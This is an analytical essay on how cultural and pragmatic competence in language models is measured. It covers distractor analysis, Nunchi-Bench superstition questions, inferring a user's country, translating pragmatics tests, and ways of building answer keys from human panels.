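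One of their questions shows how to handle a distractor that is more popular than the intended answer. A switch connects a company computer to either the main network or the accounting network, never both, and students have to choose what this design best prevents. The team's answer was that it prevents employees from reaching the accounting server from home. In an online trial, significantly more people chose unauthorised access to the accounting network. The team still preferred its own answer, but it saw some merit in the other one and narrowed its wording. Sherman and colleagues point out that a wrong option can be more popular than the right one without being faulty, since such tests are meant to find common misconceptions.

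In a cultural test, a wrong option that most models choose may be an excellent trap, but if most people in the place being asked about, such as Chengdu, choose it, the answer key needs rechecking.

### Learning from which wrong option people chose

Ordinary scoring ignores the differences between wrong answers. The nominal response model, developed by the psychometrician Darrell Bock, uses them to estimate ability. For a person of ability $\theta$, the probability of choosing option $k$ is:

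$$P(k \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + d_k}}{\sum_i e^{a_i\theta + d_i}}$$

The average person has $\theta = 0$, and someone one standard deviation above average has $\theta = 1$. The number $d_k$ reflects how popular an option is with average test-takers, and $a_k$ reflects how the option's appeal changes with ability. As $\theta$ rises, people move from options with a low $a_k$ to those with a high one. The sum in the formula covers all the options, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

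The table shows how this could look for the festival item. I invented the values of $a_k$ and $d_k$ and used the model to calculate the percentages from them.

| Option | $a_k$ | $d_k$ | Weaker ($\theta = -1$) | Average ($\theta = 0$) | Stronger ($\theta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best answer | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8% | 29% | 58% |
| 2. Open inquiry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12% | 24% | 26% |
| 3. Faulty analogy | −0.2 | −0.5 | 12% | 11% | 5% |
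| 4. Literal reading | −0.6 | 0.4 | 45% | 27% | 9% |
| 5. Universalist fallacy | −1.0 | −0.7 | 22% | 9% | 2% |

Stronger test-takers choose option 2 more often than weaker ones do, although it isn't the best answer. By the usual rule it would be a bad distractor, but here the pattern supports giving it partial credit. Option 4 is much more popular than option 5, but test-takers choose both less often as ability rises. The model separates an option's popularity from its quality. Someone who chose option 2 would get a higher ability estimate than someone who chose option 5, even though exact-match scoring would give both zero.

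Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory*, applied a version of the model to 12,388 sets of answers from physics students on a test about force and motion. They assumed that students who get more questions right also tend to choose better wrong answers. On one question, 27% of students chose the correct answer and 52% chose the same wrong option. The model ranked a different wrong option, chosen by only 3%, as the best, so giving partial credit for popular mistakes would have rewarded the wrong students.

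Such rankings can be unstable. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, compared those answers with a second large set, this time without telling the model which options were correct. The model identified the correct option for all 47 questions in both sets, but the order of the wrong options changed for most questions. For seven questions, the most popular wrong option ranked as the best mistake in one set and as the worst, or tied for worst, in the other. The rare but good mistake, however, kept its place in every analysis, and students chose it more often after a physics course than before, which suggests that it was a step towards the right answer.

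The choice of wrong option may not reflect ability at all. Haberman, Liu and Lee (2019), in *Distractor Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, compared three statistical models on data from an international language test. One assumes that, among people who answer wrongly, the option chosen is unrelated to proficiency. A test designer can fit models with and without this assumption before giving credit for better mistakes.

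Cultural tests pose a further difficulty because the model estimates ability from the test itself, rating test-takers as stronger when their answers fit the general pattern. In physics that pattern reflects Newton's laws, but on questions about manners it may reflect the tastes of whichever group is larger. If most test-takers were Mexican, the model might rank highly the mistakes that Mexicans find forgivable, regardless of what people in Chengdu thought of them. Running the analysis separately for each group would show whether this had happened.

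Language models also can't supply enough data. Smith and colleagues suggest about 20 test-takers for every option on the test. CAB-Igbo has 1,184 options, which would require 23,680 test-takers, but Uzor and colleagues had only eight models. Asking the same model thousands of times wouldn't help, because the answers would all come from one test-taker. A more practical approach is to estimate the values from people's answers and then use those values to score the models. This assumes that a mistake means the same thing whether a person or a model makes it.

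### Does a model's choice reveal a misconception?

Uzor and colleagues argue that a model's choice of a Western default reveals a specific misunderstanding rather than a generic error. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a single choice is weak evidence for it.

A model can be marked wrong without choosing a wrong option. In CAB-Igbo, the model GPT-OSS 20B left 60.5% of its multiple-choice answers empty because its reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer, and the scoring counted these as wrong. On the questions it did answer, with the options in their original order, it was right 97.0% of the time.

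Other errors may come from poor reading. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% when the instructions and questions were in English, but 46.1% when both were in Igbo. If it rejected a Western default in English but chose it in Igbo, it more likely misread the Igbo than had a misconception in only one language. Shuffling the options also lowered some models' scores, so an option's position can affect whether a model chooses it.

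A misconception should be more stable than that. The model should choose the same wrong option when the order of the options changes and when someone rewords the question, and it should choose the same kind of wrong option on other questions. Western defaults make up a third of CAB-Igbo's distractors, so a model that chose wrong options at random would pick them for about a third of its errors. In 20 errors, it would pick 11 or more Western defaults only about 4% of the time. That many would be fairly good evidence of a Western bias, provided the different kinds of distractor were equally tempting in other respects.

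Strong models often make too few mistakes to show a pattern. GPT-4o mini averaged 98.2% on the English questions, which leaves about five errors in 296 questions to divide among four categories. The Igbo questions produce more errors, but it is harder to tell whether those errors come from misconceptions or poor reading.

Free-text answers provide another check on whether models hold the misconceptions in the distractors, because the linguist who graded them used all four distractor categories as error labels, along with nine others. The main label on most of the English answers was fabrication, which isn't one of the four categories. The models mostly invented things that weren't in any distractor. Shallow description and Western default were also frequent, but usually as secondary labels. If the models held the misconceptions, the four distractor categories should have been the usual main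 labels.

A developer can use a stable pattern in a model's answers without deciding whether the model believes anything. If a chatbot keeps choosing option 5 however the options are ordered and worded, it has a tendency that needs correcting. But the developer also has to find out whether the chatbot writes such replies when it isn't given options.

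## How do open questions reveal whether a model applies what it knows?

Kim and Lee built Nunchi-Bench, a test on Korean superstitions, to compare what models recognise with what they use. It has one multiple-choice question for each of 31 superstitions. Its open questions describe everyday situations in which a superstition matters, without mentioning the superstition.

### Trap questions and interpretation questions

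A trap question comes from a user who doesn't know Korean culture and is about to go against a superstition by accident. The user has to ask for advice ("Would it be okay to...?") and give an innocent motive that makes "yes" the natural answer. In one example, a user's Korean roommate loves seaweed soup and has been stressed about her exams, so the user wants to cook it for her on exam day. Some Koreans avoid the soup before exams because seaweed is slippery, and they associate slipping with failing. The roommate's taste and stress both make the plan seem like a good idea, so a model that doesn't think of the superstition has no reason to object.

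In an interpretation question, the user asks why someone reacted in a negative or puzzling way. Kim and Lee add clues to steer models away from other explanations. In the autograph scene, for example, the signer remarks that the fan didn't seem likely to resell the autograph.

There are 92 trap questions and 124 interpretation questions, or about four of each kind per superstition. Eight superstitions, including the belief that shaking your legs drives away luck, have no trap questions because they didn't suit the format. Every open question exists in English and Korean. In each language, the other person is identified as Korean in one version and has no stated nationality in another.

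Twelve Koreans checked the 256 questions, including the multiple-choice ones, with three people looking at each. Kim and Lee kept the 247 that at least two of the three considered related to a Korean superstition. The reviewers didn't say how much the superstition would bother the people in the scene.

### Scoring the seaweed soup

A grader, in this case GPT-4 Turbo, gives each open answer between −1 and 2 points. The replies in this table are invented examples.

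| Score | What the reply does | A reply about the soup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Takes the specific superstition into account | "That's kind, but some Koreans avoid seaweed soup before exams because it's slippery. Could you make it the day after?" |
| 1 | Mentions cultural differences only in general | "Customs around food vary, so check with her first." |
| 0 | Doesn't mention cultural differences | "Yes! It's light and nutritious, and she'll be touched." |
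| −1 | Brings in wrong or irrelevant cultural information | "Koreans eat seaweed soup on birthdays, so she may think you have the wrong date." |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's actual answer resembled the third reply, calling the soup "a great idea". The last reply starts from the fact that Koreans eat seaweed soup on birthdays, but misses the problem and scores lower than saying nothing. This penalty discourages models from inventing customs to gain points.

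However, a model that ended every answer with "customs vary, so check first" would earn one point on each of the 92 trap questions. The best of the 12 models in the main study, Claude 3 Opus, scored 93 out of a possible 184 on the English questions that said the other person was Korean. A model could therefore get about half marks without knowing anything about Korea. Kim and Lee also show how many answers received each score, and the number of 2s is better evidence of applied knowledge than the total.

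The scale also leaves out most of what makes advice good. A reply that named the exam superstition and mocked it could still earn 2 points, unless the grader considered it a stereotype. Of the three qualities in the SAGE guidelines, the scale covers awareness of misalignment but barely measures attitude or pragmatic fit.

### Recognising a problem is harder than explaining one

The table shows the best score in the main study and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of five models that Kim and Lee added later.

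| Questions | Maximum | Best of the original 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, English | 31 | 30 | 31 |
| Trap, English, "Korean" stated | 184 | 93 | 155 |
| Trap, English, no nationality | 184 | 22 | 78 |
| Trap, Korean, "Korean" stated | 184 | 67 | 149 |
| Trap, Korean, no nationality | 184 | 48 | 121 |
| Interpretation, English, "Korean" stated | 248 | 184 | 236 |
| Interpretation, English, no nationality | 248 | 95 | 148 |

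Among the original models, the best reached 97% on multiple choice, 74% on interpretation questions and 51% on trap questions when the English text mentioned a Korean. Interpretation questions, which ask about an odd reaction, are easier because they reveal that there is something to explain. In a trap question, the model has to notice the problem itself, and the user's good intentions make that less likely.

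According to a Korean saying, an apple eaten at night is poison. When asked in a multiple-choice question how Koreans regard apples eaten in the evening, most of the original models picked "as poison". Yet all 12 failed the trap questions about the saying. A model failed if none of its answers earned 2 points and more of them scored 0 or −1 than scored 1. In one trap question, a user plans to serve apples to a Korean mother-in-law at night. Claude 3 Opus called them a great dessert choice if she likes fruit and has no allergies.

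The models might have guessed the multiple-choice answer without knowing the saying. The other options were a healthy snack, a dessert and a traditional medicine, and asking how a culture regards apples at one particular time of day suggests that the answer is unusual. Claude 3 Opus gave better evidence of knowing the belief when an interpretation question had it explain a reaction. It wrote in its own words that some Koreans believe apples cause indigestion at night, but only after the question had made clear that something was wrong.

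The advice about the mother-in-law was less clearly bad. In Kim and Lee's quiz, 82% of the young Koreans could complete the saying, but a guest who knows it may still be happy to get an apple after dinner. To call the missing warning a failure of advice, a test designer would need to ask Koreans whether they would want one.

Knowledge and use were also only loosely related across models. Models' English multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.51 with their scores on the English trap questions that mentioned a Korean, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With 12 models, that could easily be chance. Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably but not closed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every multiple-choice question correctly and scored 84% on the same trap questions.

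### When nobody says the roommate is Korean

Without a stated nationality, the best trap score in English fell from 93 to 22. Kim and Lee conclude that cultural cues help models give suitable answers. Another explanation is that the models had less reason to mention Korea.

If the question about a birthday cake with a friend's name in red doesn't say where the friend is from, nothing in it points to Korea. A chatbot that warned about every belief concerning red, names or cakes would be tiresome, so it is reasonable not to mention the Korean one, but an answer that leaves it out scores 0. In the seaweed soup question, the dish itself is a clue, so a model might sensibly add one sentence in case the roommate is Korean.

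The scale doesn't distinguish between a careful mention and a guess. "If she's Korean, she may prefer not to eat it before an exam" and "Koreans like your roommate think it's bad luck" would probably both earn 2 points. The first is useful whether or not the roommate is Korean, while the second assumes she is because of her favourite food. Giving both the same score doesn't require models to guess people's origins, but it doesn't discourage guessing either.

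A fairer key would depend on the clues in each question. People could read the version without a nationality and estimate how likely the roommate is to be Korean. Where most readers saw no connection to Korea, an answer that left the belief out would earn full marks, and one that discussed Korea at length unprompted would lose some. Where the clues were strong, the model should mention the belief conditionally. The drop from 93 to 22 would then be partly desirable, just as Saha and colleagues want a model to become more certain about driving on the left once a question names Kenya.

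Leaving out a superstition is harder to defend in two other cases. An interpretation question asks for possible reasons, so a superstition belongs on the list even if nobody has mentioned Korea. When a question is written in Korean, the people in it are probably Korean, yet the original models scored no more than 48 points on the trap questions in that language. But the premise of those questions is odd, because a user who writes fluent Korean would probably know not to serve seaweed soup before an exam.

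### Working out where a user is from, then using it

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests models on units of measurement and currencies, where there is a definite right answer. Nearly everyone in France measures temperature in Celsius, whereas people disagree about how seriously to take superstitions. In a typical conversation, a user called Antoine contacts customer support, gives a phone number in the French format, and asks about the temperature on a thermometer in a photo. The model should answer in Celsius, or in Fahrenheit if the user is instead called James and gives an American number.

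The task has two steps, which Miao and colleagues write as:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the conversation, $B$ is the country the user may come from, and $y$ is the answer. The last term is the probability of each country, given the conversation. The term before it is the probability that the model gives a certain answer to someone from that country. A model can estimate the last term correctly and still answer badly if it doesn't use that estimate when it answers.

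To separate inferring a user's country from applying that knowledge, the researchers asked models where the user was from and, in a separate run, had them answer the user's question. The 3,672 conversations covered ten countries and dealt with temperature, distance, speed, room size and price. Some gave no information about where the user was from, some gave one or two indirect cues, such as a name or a shop, and some stated it directly, as in "I am from France". The researchers scored only the unit, so a model could misread the thermometer and still be marked correct.

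With no cues, models almost never named the right country but chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time, because many countries share the metric system. One cue raised their accuracy in naming the country to around 80%, and two cues made it almost perfect. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background.

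The gap largely closed for the larger models when the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than SAGE's experiment with explanations, because the instruction named neither the country nor the unit. Step-by-step reasoning without the instruction also helped, but less. Smaller models still had trouble connecting the steps. Gemma-4's largest version explicitly used the inferred country to choose a unit in 93% of its reasoning texts, compared with 3% for the smallest.

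The models included several open ones and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which is fast and cheap, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

People had trouble adapting too. Miao and colleagues asked people with experience of the ten countries to play the chatbot, and 91% of their answers used the expected units. But these people were mostly answering users from a country they knew well, which was easier than the models' task, and the figure excludes participants who got most of their answers wrong. When participants from outside the United States answered American users, 75% of the units were right. Some of the models' errors may reflect a difficulty that people also have in adjusting to someone else's habits.

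The study also tried questions without a fixed answer, such as whether a clock shows "afternoon" or "evening". Models gave more varied answers as the cues accumulated, but this is not necessarily a sign of adaptation. For Gemini, the first cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. An answer can change when a user mentions a local shop without suiting that user any better, so a test needs to check the direction of a change as well as whether one occurred.

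### Describing art to people who don't know the symbols

Adapting an explanation for readers from another culture can require explaining a symbol they may not recognize, as well as swapping units. In *Pragmatics Meets Culture*, Zhao, Ki and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe artworks in 75 words for either an American or a Chinese audience. One piece is a Chinese cup shaped like a lotus leaf. Its original owners associated the lotus with purity because it rises clean out of muddy water. One description that Gemma 3 wrote for Americans praised the texture of the petals and the reddish-brown clay but didn't explain what the lotus symbolized.

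There is no single right description of a cup, so the researchers graded each description by its effect on the reader. They had GPT-5 write 481 six-option questions about symbols in 281 American and Chinese artworks. Another language model played the reader and answered the questions using each description. A good description should help a reader from the other culture get more answers right.

Gemma's descriptions barely helped the simulated reader from the other culture, who scored 71.5% without a description and 73.2% with one. The researchers then had Gemma write ten more descriptions of each artwork and choose the one it estimated would best lead a reader to the correct answers. That raised the score to 79.2%. But the selection used questions and correct answers from the dataset that Zhao and colleagues had built for the test, which gave Gemma an advantage over a museum guide, who doesn't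 know in advance what visitors will be asked.

The results for human readers were less encouraging. Ten Americans and ten Chinese people answered questions before and after reading a description. The table gives their accuracy on art from the other culture.

| Description | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's first attempt | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemma's selected version | 34.5% | 40.0% |

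People did not answer significantly better with one kind of description than with the other. Participants preferred the selected versions for understanding the art and said these versions explained more unfamiliar symbols, but also more symbols they already knew, so the model was explaining more in general as well as adapting to its audience.

The simulated reader was a poor substitute for these people. Without any description, it answered over 70% of the questions about art from the other culture correctly, while the people answered about a third correctly. On art from their own culture, people scored only 36% to 48% before reading, compared with 90% for the simulation. Many of the questions evidently concern meanings that a language model can state but that ordinary people in the culture don't know. A reply could improve the score by explaining these meanings and still leave out what a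 visitor would want to hear.

In a description for a Chinese audience, Gemma remarked that the theme of an American photograph of a dying chestnut tree was "deeply resonant in Chinese philosophy". The remark refers to the audience's culture but doesn't explain anything about American culture. A grader who looked only for signs of cultural adaptation might give it credit.

### Seventeen clay pots

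Asking a model to complete a metaphor tests whether it can draw on a culture when there are many good answers. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like...". In each prompt, they named one of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil) or none, and told the model to avoid clichés. They used five concepts and ran each combination of concept and country condition 20 times, which produced 600 metaphors, all in English.

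The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the 20 attempts. A distance of 0 means the metaphors have the same meaning, and larger distances mean more variety. Metaphors for freedom with no country named varied most, at 0.228. Those for death in India varied least, at 0.066, because 17 of the 20 compared death to a clay pot that breaks and lets the air inside rejoin the sky. Most of the metaphors for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

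The image of the pot comes from the Hindu philosophy of Advaita Vedanta, and that of the leaf from an old Chinese idiom. A grader who saw either answer alone would probably give it high marks, so the narrowness appears only when someone repeats the question. A test of this kind of creativity needs several answers from the same model. It also needs a human comparison, which Chang and colleagues don't provide. Twenty Indian writers might give far more varied answers, or several might also choose the pot.

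The study found weaker support for its other claim, that answers with no country named lean towards the United States. In 20 comparisons between the American metaphors and those of another country, the unlabelled metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in six and to the other country's in two, with no significant difference in the remaining 12. Closeness may also reflect vocabulary. An Indian metaphor about a stepwell differs from an unlabelled one partly because it contains the word "stepwell", even if the underlying thought is the same.

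When a prompt doesn't name a culture, models may leave out cultural references. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people and models wrote deliberately ambiguous clues. People referred to films such as *Frozen*, to stock phrases and to the band Metallica. The models mostly avoided such references, even when the prompt invited allusions. It is hard to tell whether the models failed to come up with references or left them out as unsuitable for an unknown audience. The study suggests testing this by describing the audience to the models.

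### Asking instead of assuming

A chatbot that doesn't know where the roommate is from could ask. Wang and Suresh (*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, 2026) examined what models do when an answer depends on the country and the question doesn't name one. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as unemployment insurance and protections for free speech, in English and in Chinese.

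All seven models leaned towards China's rules more often in Chinese and towards American rules more often in English. With no extra instructions, the four American models assumed China in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts and the United States in 29% of their answers to English ones. Most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. Models committed to one country more often when told to give a single answer. All seven together then used American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese ones.

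A Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks about unemployment benefits could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong country. The same caution applies to Nunchi-Bench's Korean questions, because the language of a question makes some countries more likely but doesn't establish where a Korean speaker's roommate is from.

Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the user's location or say which country an answer covers. They didn't measure how often models asked, because their categories record only which country an answer assumes. Their prompts were bare noun phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and a person who typed that might expect an encyclopedia entry. Someone who mentioned having just lost a job would have given a model more reason to ask where they lived.

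*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes an experiment in which six models recommended recipes to a simulated user across 1,200 conversations. GPT-4o played the user, with details taken from the real breakfast habits of ten volunteers. An automated judge scored each model's effort to understand the user through questions and how well the final recipe suited that user. The Llama models asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. Aya-8B, another open model, improved only when the prompt told it to ask about the user's background.

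Seven of the volunteers rated some of the conversations and ranked the models much as the judge had, but they found the recipes repetitive, shallow and often clichéd. A model can ask about someone's background and then use the answer to pick a stereotype. A test should therefore check whether the advice changes sensibly when the user's answer changes, and not just count the questions.

Wang and Suresh point out that repeated requests for clarification can burden newcomers who don't know the local terms. With the seaweed soup, a conditional warning would usually be quicker than asking about the roommate's nationality. Asking makes more sense when the possible answers lead to very different advice, as they do with unemployment benefits.

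### Speaking as "we" or about "them"

A chatbot can phrase even correct and relevant knowledge badly. It could say "many Koreans avoid writing names in red" or "we never write names in red". The second sounds warmer but wrongly implies that the chatbot is Korean. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) examined such choices in about 1.1 million answers to questions from Reddit. Three open models each answered 376,350 questions from forums about seven countries, including India, Korea and Turkey.

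Automated judges recorded whether an answer took an insider's point of view, generalised about a group, or used human-like language, such as expressions of empathy. They also checked whether it followed Grice's maxims, under which speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. The researchers used no answer key because they weren't measuring accuracy.

In most cases, the models wrote as outsiders, didn't generalise about groups and showed little human-like emotion. Ministral, a French model, took an insider's view, such as by saying "we", about 11 percentage points more often than Gemma and Llama. It also generalised more, but taking an insider's view and generalising were largely unrelated. Answers that followed Grice's maxims, which include being clear and relevant, were no more likely to take an insider's view.

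Answers that seemed to come from an insider were also more likely to seem empathetic. Pawar and colleagues warn that this could mislead both people and automated judges, who might mistake a sympathetic tone for cultural understanding. But the wording may explain part of the link. "I understand how frustrating that is" contains both a first-person pronoun and an expression of sympathy, and the same language model judged both qualities. The judges were also fallible on the rarer labels. When one marked an answer as generalising, two human checkers each agreed only 71% of the time.

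An outsider's stance can be appropriate, so a grader needs to know who will be speaking before deciding which stance is right. If the signer asks why the fan refused the red autograph, an answer about what many Koreans believe makes clear whose belief it is and leaves room for individual differences. If a Korean user asks for help with a note to a friend, the note should sound like an insider's, because the user will sign it.

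## Who should write the items, and who decides which answers are acceptable?

Only people who know how members of a culture write can tell whether a note sounds natural there, so these tests depend on someone's judgement. The item writers judge first, when they choose the situations and draft the replies. Experts or panels of ordinary people then decide which replies are acceptable.

### What translators had to rewrite

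Many tests start as translations, because writing new questions is slow. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) describes how the first two pragmatics tests for Slovene were made. SloPragEval has 300 questions about what a speaker means, and SloPragMega has 105 about irony, metaphor and humour. Translation and linguistics students drafted the questions, revised each other's work and voted on difficult cases. Brglez and Vintar then revised the questions several times.

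Some questions needed only new names, but others needed new content. In one English question, a mother says her son's new girlfriend is "100% polyester", meaning she seems unnatural. In the Slovene version, the mother says the girlfriend is playing "blind mice", a children's game, which suggests she is being insincere. The wrong options had to change too, so one about polyester clothes became one about playing hide-and-seek with children.

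Jokes were the hardest to translate. In one English joke, a famous French mime has died, and the doctor says, "He went quietly." The literal Slovene translation of "quietly" lacks the double meaning. In the Slovene replacement, a circus dismisses two clowns suspected of theft, and a reporter asks whether there was any trouble. The spokeswoman replies that they left *brez cirkusa*, which literally means "without a circus" and figuratively "without a fuss". The new joke works well in a Slovene test, but it is a different question from the English one, so a model's results on the two are not directly comparable.

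Smaller changes can also matter. In another question, Emily, who lives in the Middle East, has stayed at a forest resort in the United States. A friend asks how she liked it, and she says, "It was so green." In the Slovene version, Ema lives in a city and has stayed in a cabin in the woods. Brglez and Vintar say they kept the intended meaning, but Emily's home in the Middle East may have been a clue. Someone used to a dry landscape might say this with delight, while from a city-dweller it could be faint praise. One of the answer options is that she didn't enjoy the holiday.

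SloPragEval also inherited faults from an earlier translation. The original questions were in Korean, and the Slovene team worked from an English version in which one option has Emily disappointed by "a forest beach instead of a beach". The team machine-translated the versions in other languages to work out what such phrases meant. In some questions, the earlier translators had adapted the speaker's remark but not the answers.

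Fifty-seven volunteers each answered 50 SloPragEval questions. They chose the keyed answer about 85% of the time overall, but only about 67% of the time when the speaker was being deliberately unclear. GPT-5 scored 81% overall and 67% on the unclear remarks. Brglez and Vintar conclude that such remarks are difficult for both people and models, but some of the keyed answers may instead be doubtful. If the wrong answers to a question were spread across the options, the question was probably hard, but if most volunteers who missed it chose the same option, that option may be a second legitimate reading. The published averages don't show how the wrong answers were distributed.

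Brglez and Vintar recommend building such tests from material in the target language where possible, and checking them with native speakers.

### One test in English and Chinese

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test with 943 questions in English and 943 in Mandarin, used language models to write the first drafts. For 165 short scenarios, three models each drafted a Chinese version, with instructions to use Chinese names and natural expressions. Annotators scored the drafts from 1 to 5 on fluency, on whether they kept the meaning and hints, and on whether each option still related to the speaker's remark in the same way. They then revised the best draft. The third criterion guards against the mismatched answers that the Slovene team found.

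One model drafted another 718 questions, each about a single indirect reply. For example, "I'm more of a night owl" became "night cat", the usual Chinese expression. Cao and colleagues dropped five jokes because their puns wouldn't work in Chinese. The Slovene team started from the same English collection but rewrote its jokes instead. Dropping jokes makes the two languages easier to compare, but it removes the humour that depends most on language.

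To check the scoring, a second annotator rescored 52 drafts, and 97.4% of the new scores were within one point of the originals. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since two annotators who gave nothing below 4 would always meet it.

The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese, while the other four averaged 66.1% and 56.3%. The difficulty of the Chinese versions can't explain both changes. The pattern also held for 60 English questions from an American sitcom and 60 Chinese questions from a Chinese one, so translation doesn't explain it either. But three of the four non-Chinese models belong to the Llama family, and these lost between 11 and 15 points each. The fourth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, lost less than one. The result may therefore reflect Llama's training more than where developers are based, and Cao and colleagues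 warn that they can't separate the two.

The sitcom questions also show how much scores depend on who sets the answer key. For the jokes, the correct answer is the punchline from the script. Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, picked that line only about 66% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 78% of the time in English and 85% in Chinese. Gemini may understand the jokes better, or it may recognize the scripts from its training data, since the researchers changed the characters' names but kept most of the wording. The native speakers also had to choose one option even if several seemed plausible, so we can't tell whether those who chose another line found the scripted punchline unfunny or only second best.

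### Letting members choose the questions

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to tests that ask the same questions about every country. One such test asks what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving, which China doesn't celebrate. The researchers wrote guidelines for question writers who grew up in a culture and still live in it, and tried the guidelines in Portugal. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, and a separate team checked them.

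The guidelines let the writers decide what counts as Portuguese culture. Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer to each question, and the answer should be different in other Portuguese-speaking countries. The questions shouldn't mention Portugal. An example is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?"

Branco and colleagues tested whether this approach helps tell models apart by comparing their 327 questions with 232 adapted from BLEnD, an existing test that covers many countries. They tested Llama models and Gervásio models, which are versions of Llama with extra training for Portuguese. They then repeated the test, instructing the models to assume a Portuguese cultural context.

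| Model | New questions | New questions, with instruction | BLEnD questions | BLEnD questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |

Without the instruction, the two large models scored 14 points apart on the new questions and less than two points apart on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines better distinguish specialised models from general ones. For the small models, however, the gap was 1.5 points (five questions) on the new set and 1.3 points (three questions) on BLEnD.

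With the instruction, Llama 70B overtook Gervásio 70B. The general model could evidently answer at least as many of the questions, but it didn't treat them as being about Portugal by default. The 14-point gap therefore mostly measures which country a model's answers default to. This matters to a user in Lisbon who doesn't say where they are, but it differs from cultural knowledge. Branco and colleagues regard the higher scores with the instruction as inflated. It would be more useful to report both scores, one for the model's default and one for its cultural knowledge.

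The guidelines also call for questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong, so low scores partly result from how the questions were selected. More importantly for tests of conversation, the guidelines require factual questions with only one possible answer. This rules out asking what the signer should say to the fan who refused the red autograph. Letting writers choose the subject is worth copying, because people from a culture may think of misunderstandings that an outsider's list of topics would miss.

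### Three ways to set a key

Suppose 20 Koreans choose the best thing for the signer to say, with these invented results:

| Reply | Votes | Majority key | Proportional key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apologise and borrow another pen | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2. Ask gently whether something is wrong | 7 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3. Say nothing and greet the next fan | 2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4. Tell the fan that ink is only ink | 0 | 0 | 0 |

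Under the majority key, only the most popular reply earns credit. The proportional key divides each reply's votes by the highest number of votes, so the second reply earns $7/11 \approx 0.64$.

A third approach is to let experts decide, as SAGE's designers largely did. Experts can explain their decisions and correct popular mistakes about facts, such as where a superstition comes from. They are less reliable about what people would like to hear. If an expert in Korean folklore thinks the signer should ask about the belief, but most fans would find being asked embarrassing, the fans are the better guide.

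A majority key is easy to understand, but it can depend on chance. Eighteen of the 20 people chose one of the first two replies. If these were equally popular among Koreans in general, a split of 11 to 7 or wider would still happen almost half the time. Another panel could easily reverse the key, and a model that preferred the second reply would go from no credit to full credit.

The proportional key reduces the effect of such reversals, but it treats popularity as a measure of quality. All 20 people might consider the second reply perfectly acceptable, even though 13 chose something else. The votes also don't show whether the fourth reply is slightly awkward or insulting. A designer who wants to know which replies are acceptable should ask the panel to judge each one separately, as Liu did with his students' requests.

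### When a model should match the spread of opinion

Some researchers compare how often a model gives each answer with how often people do. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of proportions:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the panel that chose reply $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of the model's answers that did. A distance of 0 means that the proportions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. The panel's shares are 55%, 35%, 10% and 0%. A model that always picks the first reply matches the majority but is some way from the panel:

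$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(0.45 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0\right) = 0.45$$

The next table compares this model with one that varies its answers exactly as the panel did and one that picks at random.

| Model | Average credit, majority key | Average credit, proportional key | Distance from panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first reply | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Picks each reply as often as the panel did | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
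| Picks at random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The proportional key doesn't reward a model for matching the panel's spread of answers, because a model still gets full marks by always picking the most popular one. If models are scored by how far their spread of answers is from the panel's, even the random model beats the one that always picks the most popular answer, although it tells an anxious fan a quarter of the time that the ink has no symbolic meaning.

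Matching the spread is therefore a poor goal when one person wants advice. The signer needs a good reply, and advising every tenth signer to ignore the fan wouldn't help anyone. Matching the spread is a better goal when the task is to represent a population, such as simulating survey answers or writing dialogue for 20 different Korean characters. If a user asks how Koreans would react, a single answer can describe the spread by saying most would want another pen but some wouldn't mind being asked. A grader can then compare that description with the panel's answers without asking the model the same question many times.

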